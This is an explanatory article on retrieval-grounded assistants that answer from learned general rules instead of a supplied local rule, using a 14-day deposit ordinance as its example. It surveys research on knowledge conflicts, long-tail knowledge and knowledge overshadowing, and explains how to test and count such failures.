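# When AI assistants apply the usual rule instead of the local rule they were given

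## What it means for a learned rule to override a supplied one

A retrieval-grounded assistant is a language model paired with a search step. For each question, the system fetches passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Organisations build such assistants when they want answers drawn from a particular body of text, such as a town's ordinances or a company's handbook.

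The model also has knowledge from training. Usually this agrees with the supplied document, and nobody notices which one produced the answer. When they disagree, the model sometimes answers from its training, even though the right document was in the input. This can easily happen with local rules, because they are often exceptions to rules that hold nearly everywhere else.

### How a model stores what it has learned

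A language model is a large neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights end up storing grammar, facts and rules. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because the weights are also called parameters. A plainer term is learned knowledge.

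A model given the words "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" continues with "German", without a document to consult. The model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a numerical representation of every word. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes factual recall mainly to one component of each layer, the multi-layer perceptron, whose fixed weights link some features to others. When the feature for a particular person is strongly active, this component adds facts associated with that person to the representation.

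Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested how many layers a model needs to retrieve a single fact, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. They ran Merkel's name through only a few layers and filled in the others with activity from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still produced "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. In both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most could also be retrieved through at least one alternative set of layers. So a fact isn't stored in a single place in the weights, and blocking one set of layers may well leave another that can retrieve it. Models can also store many facts. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, cites an estimate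 by Allen-Zhu and Li of about two bits of knowledge per parameter, or about two gigabytes for a model with eight billion parameters.

Hochman and colleagues studied one-word facts, not legal rules. It seems fairly safe to guess that a legal deadline or duty is scattered across the weights in the same way. If so, nobody can edit the weights to remove a rule for one town while keeping it for the rest of the country.

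A model's prior on a question is the answer it leans towards based on its weights alone, before it reads any supplied text, and how strongly it leans that way. For rules, the prior tends to be the version that appears in most written sources.

### Why builders expect the passages to settle the answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name, usually shortened to RAG. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of at most 100 words and turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar matters lie close together. The question became a vector too. A retriever picked the five or ten chunks that matched it best, and a second model, the generator, took the question and a chunk joined end to end and wrote an answer. In one version of the method, the probability of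 an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a weighted sum over the fetched chunks $z$:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the weight the retriever gives the chunk. The second is the probability the generator gives the answer, given the question and the chunk. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler arrangement, in which the model generates from a single prompt containing the passages and the question. In both arrangements, the output also depends on $\theta$, the generator's weights, which hold everything the model learned in training, and nothing in the mathematics gives the retrieved text priority over them.

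Builders nonetheless have decent grounds for expecting a model to follow the passage it is given over what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using first a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then a 2018 copy. With the copy from the matching year, it named the right leader 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the copies swapped, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Replacing the documents therefore changed the answers without retraining. People can also read and edit the documents, which they can't do with weights. These advantages are what attract organisations whose rules change every year.

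The test was easy, though. The generator had about 400 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and probably had only a weak prior about who governed Peru. Even so, it could still answer some questions from its weights. On one set of questions, it got 11.8% right when none of the fetched passages contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage, and for ordinary trivia it is. It becomes a problem when the model has confidently learned one answer and the document gives another.

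### The deposit example

Suppose a town ordinance requires landlords to return a tenant's deposit within 14 days of the tenant moving out, while nearly everywhere else the limit is 30 days. The 30-day limit is the general norm, the rule that holds in most places and appears most often in written sources. The 14-day limit is a local exception, a rule that is valid in one place and differs from the norm.

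A tenant asks the town's housing assistant how long her landlord has. The system retrieves the ordinance, which allows 14 days, and places it in the input, but the assistant answers 30 days. If the tenant believes this, she waits 16 days longer than she needs to before complaining. A landlord who believes it and takes the full 30 days breaks the law.

This is a knowledge conflict, meaning that the supplied text and the model's learned knowledge lead to different answers. It is also a prior override only if the model had the applicable local rule in its input, could state that rule, and still answered according to the general norm.

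The middle condition matters most, and there is good evidence that models can meet it and still fail. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti gave models the rules of a chess variant in which captures work differently. In some games, the model reasoned that a move broke the stated rule and then played it anyway. Co and Konuganti distinguish this failure from not knowing the rule, which seems right.

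Other papers use "override" more loosely or in the opposite sense. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "misleading-context overrides" for cases where a bad passage displaces a correct memory. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) labels a sub-question "overridden" if the model fails when told to use only the evidence but succeeds when it may draw on memory or gets no evidence. The label applied to 28.4% of the paper's medical sub-questions, but it includes cases where the fetched passage lacked what the model needed and the model answered from memory, so the figure is not a rate of prior override.

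### Five failures that look the same from outside

The tenant sees "30 days" and nothing else. Several quite different faults could have produced it, and they call for different repairs.

The most common fault may be that the retriever never fetched the ordinance. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) examined a system answering questions that need several passages, and in 382 of its 551 wrong answers at least one required passage was never retrieved. Finding several passages is harder than finding a single ordinance, so the proportion will not carry over. With better search guidance, wrong answers with missing passages fell to 234, but total wrong answers fell only to 533. Most of the improvement in retrieval was offset by cases where the system had more of the evidence and still answered incorrectly.

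A search can also find the relevant passage without it affecting the answer. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) studied agents, models that run their own searches, and found that some retrieved candidate snippets and then answered without opening any. A simple rule that forced a read before answering raised accuracy by 14.9 to 19.9 points on the runs that would otherwise have skipped it. The housing assistant might likewise see a search result titled "Residential tenancies" and reply from memory. Or the ordinance might be in the input among twenty other passages and have no effect on the answer.

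A model can also follow the supplied rule but apply it incorrectly. If the tenant moved out on 20 March, the last day under the ordinance is 3 April. An assistant that writes "14 days, so 5 April" is using the right rule but has miscounted. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a clear example of this kind of error. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had to decide whether all the numbers in a list were positive, and the prompt spelled out the procedure: assume yes, scan from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. The instructions helped on short and moderate lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. The task has no common rival rule for the model to fall back on, so the model must have failed in applying the procedure.

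Sometimes the model's answer applies to a different place from the one the user asked about. A tenant gives a street address but not the town, and the assistant answers for the state as a whole. Its answer, "30 days", might even be true for the state. This error is especially likely in law. *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, by Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, contrasts law with medicine on the ground that legal truth depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the rank of the source.

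Lastly, the model may reject the ordinance on purpose and say why, for instance because state law pre-empts the town's limit or because the text looks like a repealed version. The model may be right, since supplied text sometimes shouldn't be followed. Even if it is wrong, a reader can check the stated reason, whereas an override gives no reason to check. An operator can also ask a model to reject supplied text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a false sentence about, say, who directed a film, and told them either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 followed the document every time when told to use only the document. When told to use its own knowledge, it followed the document 6.1% of the time, so it was still obeying the instruction when it rejected the text.

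Existing schemes for sorting RAG errors tend to merge some of these cases. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool for diagnosing such systems, has a class named "Not Extracted" for answers that are wrong although all the required evidence reached the model. That class would include an unnoticed ordinance, and could also include a botched date or an override by the model's prior. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) comes closer, with a class named "parametric override" that accounts for 8.1% of failures in a taxonomy built from more than 150 papers. This class covers cases where the generator answers from its weights and ignores the retrieved text, whether or not the model could have stated the text's rule.

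The distinction matters in practice because counting only wrong answers can hide a change in the type of error. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller open models on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and separated errors in which the models kept their learned answer from errors in which they took the wrong thing from the text. The rates were 16.4% and 7.1%. With prompts to stick to the text, the first rate fell to 9% and the second doubled to 14.1%, so the total barely changed.

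### A test with four versions of the input

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PRISM*, a benchmark for locating the causes of model errors, that final-answer scores cannot show why a model failed, and that the tester has to vary the input instead. The natural way to do this for a local rule is to ask the same question in four separate conversations, changing only the supplied text. Doyle and Tucker used a similar design in their study of American state law, *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*. They kept the prompt fixed, swapped the rule, and wrote the facts so that each rule led to a different outcome.

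It is easy to write a test question that doesn't show which rule the assistant applied. The answer to "Was a deposit returned after 20 days on time?" is no under a 14-day limit, but yes under both a 23-day and a 30-day limit. Asking for the last permissible day works better because each limit gives a different date. For a tenant who left on 20 March, that day is 3 April under a 14-day limit, 12 April under a 23-day limit and 19 April under a 30-day limit.

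Asking the question without any text reveals the model's prior. If the model answers 19 April, it leans towards 30 days. If it has no clear leaning, a later answer of 19 April needs an explanation other than the prior.

With the real ordinance in the input, the question becomes the conflict case itself.

The next version of the ordinance is changed to read 30 days, which matches the rule the model learned, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that the model used the text. A wrong answer suggests that the model has trouble with dates or with the format of the question, which would also have made the conflict case unreliable.

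The remaining version uses an invented limit of 23 days, which presumably no place has ever adopted. Some real towns might have a 14-day rule, so a model could reach 3 April partly from memory, but it could hardly reach 12 April that way. A model that handles the 23-day limit correctly can evidently read an unfamiliar limit and apply it.

After the conflict case, the tester asks the model to state the rule it was given. A correct answer shows that the model could read and access the rule, which is what the definition requires. It doesn't show that the rule played any part in the model's earlier answer, because a model that paid little attention to the ordinance while answering may still quote it perfectly when asked. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, that record is better evidence, as in the chess games where the objection to a move appeared before the move itself.

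| What went wrong | Answer with the ordinance supplied | What the other checks show |
|---|---|---|
| Prior override | 19 April, with no reason for setting the ordinance aside | With no text the model also says 19 April; afterwards it states the 14-day limit |
| Passage never fetched | 19 April in the live system | The ordinance is missing from the logged input, and adding it by hand corrects the answer |
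| Passage not noticed | 19 April | The ordinance is in the input, but the model cannot state its limit |
| Rule misapplied | Often a date that fits none of the rules | Similar slips appear with the 30-day and 23-day versions |
| Wrong place assumed | 19 April, for the state or another town | Naming the town in the question corrects the answer |
| Source rejected | 19 April, with a reason | The model states the 14-day limit and explains why it did not use it |

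Real results will be messier than the table. A single run can combine two faults, and a model may give a reason for rejecting the ordinance that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. The controls are still useful. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* reports that performance collapsed when the statement of the variant's rules was removed, so the text had strongly influenced even models that often played against it. It also reports that testers can see the override only if they select positions where the familiar rule and the stated rule lead to different moves.

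### Counting overrides

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about deposits in the town, each with the ordinance in the input, and that without the ordinance the model would have applied the 30-day norm every time. The model applies the ordinance's 14-day limit in 70 answers and the 30-day norm in 22. The other 8 give something else, such as a different date or a refusal. When the tester then asks what the ordinance requires, the model gives the 14-day limit in 18 of the 22 cases. Those 18 are prior overrides, as long as none of those answers gives a reason for rejecting the ordinance or is about another place. In the other 4, the model apparently failed to identify the rule.

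The context-following rate is the share of conflict cases in which the answer matches the supplied text, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. An older measure comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced that answer with another of the same type, so that a passage on the First World War had the United States declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. Each model response was then the original answer, the substitute or something else. With $p_o$ for the share of originals and $p_s$ for the share of substitutes, the memorization ratio is

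$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

For the deposit questions that is 22/(22 + 70), about 24%. The share of prior overrides is 18%, which neither measure gives.

The ratio can mislead because it leaves out the "something else" answers. A more evasive model might apply 14 days in 40 answers and 30 days in 12, and hedge in the other 48. Its memorization ratio would be 12/52, or 23%, which is practically unchanged, even though its context-following rate would have dropped from 70% to 40%. Such models exist. In one of Jeripity Venkata's set-ups, DeepSeek V3 gave neither the document's answer nor its own 25.5% of the time.

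A low ratio can also mislead, because the model may never have known the original answer and so had no learned answer to set aside. Longpre and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. That helps, but a model can copy an answer from a passage without having known it beforehand, and *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) warns that the lowest ratios may still include questions of this kind. The run with no text shows more directly whether the model knew the answer.

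Both measures also vary with the set-up, sometimes by a lot. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found memorization ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, for a model trained to read many passages at once. The 70% in the deposit example only illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate of how current models behave. When Jeripity Venkata put one contradicting sentence before a question of fact, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.4% of the time. The rate was 84.0% after the model had committed to its own answer. An ordinance is longer than a sentence, and an assistant has to apply it as well as repeat it, so a town can't use either rate to predict how its housing assistant will behave.

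### Faithful answers and correct answers

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied text, and correct if it is the right answer to the question. People who build retrieval-grounded assistants often talk as though the two were the same, and they mostly coincide when the documents are good.

Faithfulness to the supplied text can conflict with factual accuracy. In the altered war passage, the faithful answer is "Taiwan", but the true answer is "Germany", and a model that gives the true answer loses marks. Elchafei and colleagues report a case that was not set up deliberately. They asked GPT-4o mini for the national descent of an Ottoman Grand Vizier, where the reference answer was Serb. The model answered correctly with no documents. When it was given the retrieved passages and allowed to use its own knowledge as well, it answered "Bosnian". When it was told to use only the passages,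 it declined to answer.

This is why the deposit example tests obedience better than a doctored fact does. A passage that denies the United States fought Germany is false, so one can defend a model that answers from what it learned instead. The 14-day limit contradicts nothing the model has learned, because most places can allow 30 days while this town allows 14. As long as the ordinance is in force and the tenant lives there, the faithful answer is also the correct one, so answering 30 can't be defended on grounds of accuracy.

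An answer can also be faithful and correct without depending on the text. *The Deterministic Horizon* points out that parametric override is invisible whenever the model's own answer happens to be right. A vendor who tested the housing assistant only on towns with the usual 30-day limit could record a perfect score from a model that ignored every ordinance. Even when the answer is wrong, automatic checks can miss it. The same paper tested the faithfulness score of RAGAS, a tool for grading RAG systems, on 400 answers that experts had confirmed to be unfaithful. The score flagged 36.8% of them, and parametric override made up 38% of the ones it missed.

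## How common rules crowd out rare ones in training

A model asked about deposits in the town, but not shown its ordinance, will probably answer 30 days. There are two possible reasons. The town's 14-day rule may have appeared so seldom in the training text that the weights hardly contain it. This is a problem of long-tail knowledge, meaning facts and rules that appear rarely in training data. Or the weights may contain the 14-day rule well enough, but the model instead gives the 30-day rule, which people state in almost the same words. Researchers call this overshadowing.

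If a retrieval-grounded assistant remembers an ordinance poorly, fetching the text should fix the problem by supplying the rule it lacked. But if the model keeps applying another rule instead, putting the ordinance in the input may not be enough.

### Rare facts leave weak memories

In the classic study of rarity, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how many training documents supported each answer in a set of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant, and more than 55% when about ten thousand were.

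People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about obscure things, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether the number of relevant training documents affects accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training data, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few to begin with.

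During training, each piece of text adjusts a model's weights slightly. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that the expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to how often the fact occurs. Later adjustments from common material then often overwrite the few that came from a rare fact. They count local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts as rare knowledge of this kind. Models that do well on bar exam questions frequently make things up about these statutes and rules.

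Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found the same pattern with a simpler measure of rarity. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from a public database of facts, and used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how widely people discuss the subject of each question. Accuracy rose with the subject's popularity for nearly every type of question.

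They also found that when a type of question has only a few possible answers, models often give the most common one, such as "red" for a question about colour. Deposit deadlines come in a few round numbers, so a model that never learned the town's 14-day rule can still answer "30 days" as a sensible guess. The wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model guessed or whether the common rule suppressed a local rule it had learned.

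### How far larger models reach

Early studies gave little hope that bigger models would fix this. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, Mallen and colleagues measured 15% accuracy for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion, and 19% for a version of GPT-3. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with size, but their trend line implied that a model would need over $10^{18}$ parameters to match people. That was a weak forecast, because the line extended nearly seven orders of magnitude past the largest model on it.

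Work from 2026 gives a better picture. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50, and scored how accurate the references were. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(a \log_{10} N + b \log_{10} S + c)$$

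Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of publications on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Together, $N$ and $S$ explained 60% of the variation. Because both appear in the same sum, more parameters can make up for fewer publications.

Smith and colleagues justify the formula with an account of how models store facts. A model holds more facts than its internal representations have dimensions, so facts overlap, and recalling one brings interference from others. Frequent mention strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. The data fit this account but don't prove it. If it is right, even a weak memory is partly due to competition with everything else the model knows, rather than with one particular fact.

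An S-shaped curve would also explain the early pessimism, because small models would be on its flat bottom for very rare facts, where a small increase in size makes little difference. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested a wide range of models on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among open models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to accuracy averaged over the tiers. In the second-hardest tier, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large open model, scored 16.5% without extended reasoning and 46.4% with it. In the hardest tier, the best models scored only 22 to 28%, partly through lucky guesses.

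Li found that among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models knew no more of these facts than older models of the same size, so better training methods did not make up for smaller size.

Even a very large model may know a lot about a town but little about its rules. For prominent places and institutions, models in Li's tests gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the rates were nearly equal, at 30% and 26%. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents that never mention when it opened, so a model has to learn the year from other documents. Founding years of places were the hardest category relative to how prominent the places were. A deposit deadline seems at least as likely as a founding year to appear in only one rarely quoted document.

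### A common rule can suppress a rarer one

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied the second effect by building the competition themselves. They wrote training statements in pairs of sets. Within a pair, all statements share most of their wording. The common set has $m$ statements leading to one answer, and the rare set has $n$ statements leading to another. The relative popularity of the common set is

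$$P = \frac{m}{n}$$

For deposits, the shared wording might be "In [place], a landlord must return a deposit within". The sentence ends with "30 days" for most places but "14 days" for the town. Overshadowing occurs when the model completes the sentence with "30 days" even though the place named is the town.

Zhang and colleagues measured it with two rates. The recall rate, RR, is how often the model gives the common answer where that answer is right. The hallucination rate, HR, is how often it gives the common answer where the rare one is right. The relative hallucination rate is their ratio:

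$$R = \frac{HR}{RR}$$

If the model outputs "30 days" for 95% of the places that allow 30 days, and also 57% of the time for the town, then $R$ is 0.57/0.95, or 0.6. Dividing by RR, which is 0.95 here, adjusts for models that never learned the common rule properly.

The main experiments used no real language. Zhang and colleagues assembled the statements from randomly chosen tokens, the word fragments that models read, so that they could control exactly how often each association occurred. They trained models from scratch at ratios of 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1. To study size, they used models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, including five from Pythia, a family of open research models. $R$ rose in a straight line against the logarithm of $P$:

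$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $P_c$ come from fitting the data, and $P_c$ is the ratio at which the line crosses zero.

Rarity alone doesn't explain this result. The paper's sets contained two, five or a hundred common statements for each rare one, and the model's errors rose with that ratio even though its exposure to the rare statement stayed the same. With the ratio held at 5:1, lengthening the shared wording also raised the error rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even knowledge that isn't rare can be crowded out by more common knowledge. If a million documents gave the 30-day rule and ten thousand gave the 14-day rule, a model would almost certainly learn both, but the ratio $P$ would still be 100.

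The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on invented facts in ordinary English. The tasks covered places, dates, negation and simple logic. The curves fitted to the random-token experiments predicted the error rates on these tasks with an average relative error of 8%.

### Applying the law to 30 days and 14 days

Because the law is logarithmic, each tenfold rise in $P$ adds the same amount to $R$, wherever it starts:

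$$R(10P) - R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{10P}{P_c}\right) - \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right) = \alpha \log 10$$

With logarithms to base ten, that amount is simply $\alpha$. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 adds as much as going from 10:1 to 100:1.

As a made-up example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3, $P_c$ is 1, and 1,000 training documents state the 30-day rule while 10 state the town's. Then $P$ is 100 and $R$ is 0.6. If ten more documents about the town's rule appeared before the next model's training, $P$ would halve, but $R$ would fall only to 0.51. Lowering $R$ to 0.3 would take 100 documents about the town's rule in total, and lowering it to zero would take 1,000, as many as state the 30-day rule. With these numbers, no small town could fix the problem by publicising its ordinance.

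$R$ has to level off somewhere, because HR can't exceed 100%. The real ratio between a national norm and one town's ordinance could be in the thousands, well outside the range that Zhang and colleagues tested. Nobody can measure the ratio for most commercial models, because their makers don't publish the training data.

The finding about wording applies more directly, because a tenant's question names the town in a word or two and otherwise reads like every other question about deposits. Zhang and colleagues give an example with GPT-4o and Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box has an even chance of being alive. When a short question said that the cat was dead when it went into the box, the model put its chance of being alive at 0%. When a longer version also described the rest of the apparatus, the model answered 50%, as in the usual puzzle. This is only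 one example, but both prompts included the fact that should have settled the answer.

### Do larger models suppress more?

Zhang and colleagues found that $R$ also rises with the logarithm of model size. They suggest that larger models compress their training data more and so merge rare associations into common ones. This seems at odds with Li's finding that larger models get many more rare facts right.

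A larger model can overshadow more and still get more rare cases right if smaller models mostly produce nonsense. Suppose two models always get the common case right, so that RR is 1 and $R$ equals HR. Asked about the rare case, the smaller one gives the common answer 30% of the time, the right answer 10% and nonsense 60%. The larger one gives the common answer 45% of the time, the right answer 50% and nonsense 5%.

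There is some evidence of this pattern in real models. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions on which documented sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and had 32 models answer from memory. From the smallest model in the Qwen3.5 family (2 billion parameters) to the largest (397 billion), failed answers fell from 81% to 9%, answers giving only one account rose from 17% to 59%, and answers giving both rose from 2% to 32%.

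Whether that is more suppression depends on which answers are included. Among answers that contained at least one account and no error, the larger model gave both accounts 35% of the time, compared with 9% for the smaller one, so by this measure it suppressed the second account less. But even the best of all 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both on only 52% of questions and a single account on 45%. Pan and colleagues also counted the documents for each account in a public web corpus. A higher count for the less common account was associated with more complete answers, while a higher count for the common account was mainly associated with the model recalling anything at all.

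Leaving out an account is a milder failure than overshadowing, though, because a question about Mother Teresa's birthday gives no hint of the rarer date, while a question about deposits in the town names the town.

The stage of training may matter as much as size. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random-token data and measured overshadowing after every pass through the data. In many runs, the rate of overshadowing rose to nearly 100% early on and then fell back to zero. Larger models began overshadowing sooner and recovered faster. With larger datasets, overshadowing also began sooner, but models recovered more slowly.

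Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall in terms of the model's errors. Training adjusts the weights to reduce total error. At first most of the error comes from the common statements because there are more of them, so the model learns those and applies them too widely. Once it gets the common statements right, the rare ones account for a growing share of the remaining error, and training starts to correct those errors.

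This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which Zhang and colleagues still found overshadowing in models trained until they converged. One might expect it to have disappeared by then. Total error may have levelled off while the models were still getting the rare statements wrong, since those statements contribute little to it, but this is a guess.

The two studies also differ on the effect of $P$. Huang and colleagues found quicker recovery at higher ratios, but they held the total amount of data fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer rare statements to learn. A real corpus doesn't lose other towns' ordinances when more people write about the 30-day rule, so the earlier design seems closer to the deposit case on this point.

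Commercial models are very large and trained on enormous datasets, and in these experiments model size and dataset size had opposite effects on overshadowing. Training also usually passes over most documents only once or a few times, so it may well end before the model has recovered some rare rules. These findings don't establish whether a frontier model overshadows more or less than a small one, so there is no basis for assuming that size alone will fix the problem or make it worse.

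### What happens inside the model

Huang and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network responsible. They compared the model's activity on a rare statement and on a matching common one, and kept only the connections that most affected whether the model gave the rare answer. This reduced network is called a circuit. They focused mainly on its attention heads, which control how much each word draws on the others.

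When overshadowing fell, heads that focused on the one distinguishing token appeared in the circuit, and when it rose, some of them disappeared. In one trained model, a single head in layer 5 picked up the distinguishing token and passed it on, and the rare answer overtook the common one at that layer. For the deposit question, the equivalent would be a head that picks out the town's name. Without that head, the model would process the question as one about deposits in general.

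In a few cases, Huang and colleagues recovered the rare answer by removing connections from a model that had been giving the common one. Removing connections adds no information, so the rare answer must already have been in the weights in some form. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that suppression differs from forgetting, but it is weaker than it sounds because the researchers chose which connections to remove by searching for a network that favoured the rare answer over the common one. The examples also came from a model with 410 million parameters, trained on made-up facts about things like a "Chrono-Filter device".

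### From memory to supplied text

In nearly all of these experiments, the model had to recall the rare answer from its weights. An assistant with the ordinance in its input can read the number 14 there and use it, even if it has no memory of the town's rule.

There is good evidence that giving a model the relevant text makes up for weak memory. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models of up to 20 billion parameters a 300-word passage containing the answer to each question, the models were slightly more accurate on rare facts than on common ones, as people were. Mallen and colleagues found that a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a search system beat GPT-3 without one on questions about the least popular subjects. These models were weak by present standards, so weak memory alone shouldn't hold back a current model that has the right passage.

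But most of those rare facts had no strong competing answer. Few people are confidently wrong about where an obscure poet was born, and the same is presumably true of models. A local exception is obscure and also contradicts something that appeared thousands of times in the model's training data. The studies of rare facts therefore can't show that retrieval stops a common rule from suppressing a local exception.

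One set of results in the overshadowing paper comes closer. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral, with about 7 billion parameters each, on passages in which the original answer had been replaced, like the altered war passage. With ordinary decoding, the models gave exactly the passages' altered answers only 8.5% and 12.6% of the time. A decoding method designed to counter overshadowing raised both figures to about 27%. Similarly, *When Less is More* (2026) describes models that, when condensing a text for later use, change its statement that Einstein was "born in France" back to "born in Germany". Both tests show that learned knowledge can displace supplied text. But they used false statements about well-known facts and did not measure how the failures varied with $P$, so they do not show that the logarithmic law governs this displacement.

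Current models are also far better at repeating text from their prompt. GPT-5.5 nearly always followed a contradicting sentence in Jeripity Venkata's tests. Any suppression that remains when the text is in the prompt must therefore be much weaker than the random-token experiments suggest, at least for simple questions of fact.

Rare rules may be more easily crowded out than rare facts, because the model has to apply a rule, not just repeat it. In a medical study cited by Badhe and colleagues, open models failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases even though the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms. The prompt supplied the facts of each case, but the link from those facts to a rare diagnosis still had to come from the model's weights. An ordinance in the prompt supplies that link too, which should help a great deal. But in a long answer, the model can still fall back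 on the general norm at several points, such as when it works out the date or decides which deductions the landlord may make.

A tester could separate the two effects by asking a model about both the deposit ordinance and an equally obscure local rule that has no national counterpart, such as a duty to report a change of tenant to the town clerk within nine days. Without the text of the rules, the model should do badly on both. If weak memory were the whole problem, the model would do equally well on both once it had the text. If it still did worse on deposits, and its wrong answers clustered around 30 days, the common rule would be the most likely cause.

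## What models do when a text contradicts a fact they know

An assistant that reads the town's 14-day ordinance must accept a number that differs from the one it learned, and then use that number to work out the tenant's date. Researchers have studied the first step much more than the second, mostly with trivia. They give a model a passage that names the wrong director of a film, ask who directed it, and check which name it gives.

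### How researchers create a conflict

As in the deposit test, the tester asks a question first with no text and then with a text that supports a different answer. Choices at both steps can change the result a good deal. The tester must first decide what counts as knowing something. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had each model write its answer and the background supporting it, then showed the model that background, asked again, and dropped the question if the answer changed. On PopQA, the set of trivia questions graded by popularity, GPT-4 changed its answer 3.9% of the time and the open model Vicuna-33B 16.6%. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, kept a question only if all five of their models answered it correctly in at least 80% of attempts.

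The contradicting text can be an edited passage or a new one. Longpre and colleagues swapped the answer in a real passage for a different one, a method called entity substitution. The version built from Natural Questions is widely known as NQ-Swap. In a passage where Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven, for example, they could replace him with another person, such as the designer Mary Quant, or with an organization, such as the United Nations. Human graders found 84% of the swaps within the same type fluent, but only 16% of the swaps across types. Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the rival answer, and used a separate model to check that the passage supported it.

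Scoring is also hard because a language model that grades answers has prior beliefs too. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a passage that recommends sandpaper and motor oil for treating toothache at home. The tested model repeated this advice, which agreed with the reference answer that home treatment is possible, but GPT-4o, the grader, marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, compared with 0.90 between the humans. Many studies avoid this problem by having the model choose from a fixed list of options, which a real question, such as one from a tenant, doesn't include.

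### Two results that seemed to clash

By 2023, studies seemed to disagree about whether models keep what they learned when a passage contradicts it. Jeripity Venkata illustrates the disagreement with two results. Longpre and colleagues' models kept the learned answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues' models followed the passage about 96% of the time.

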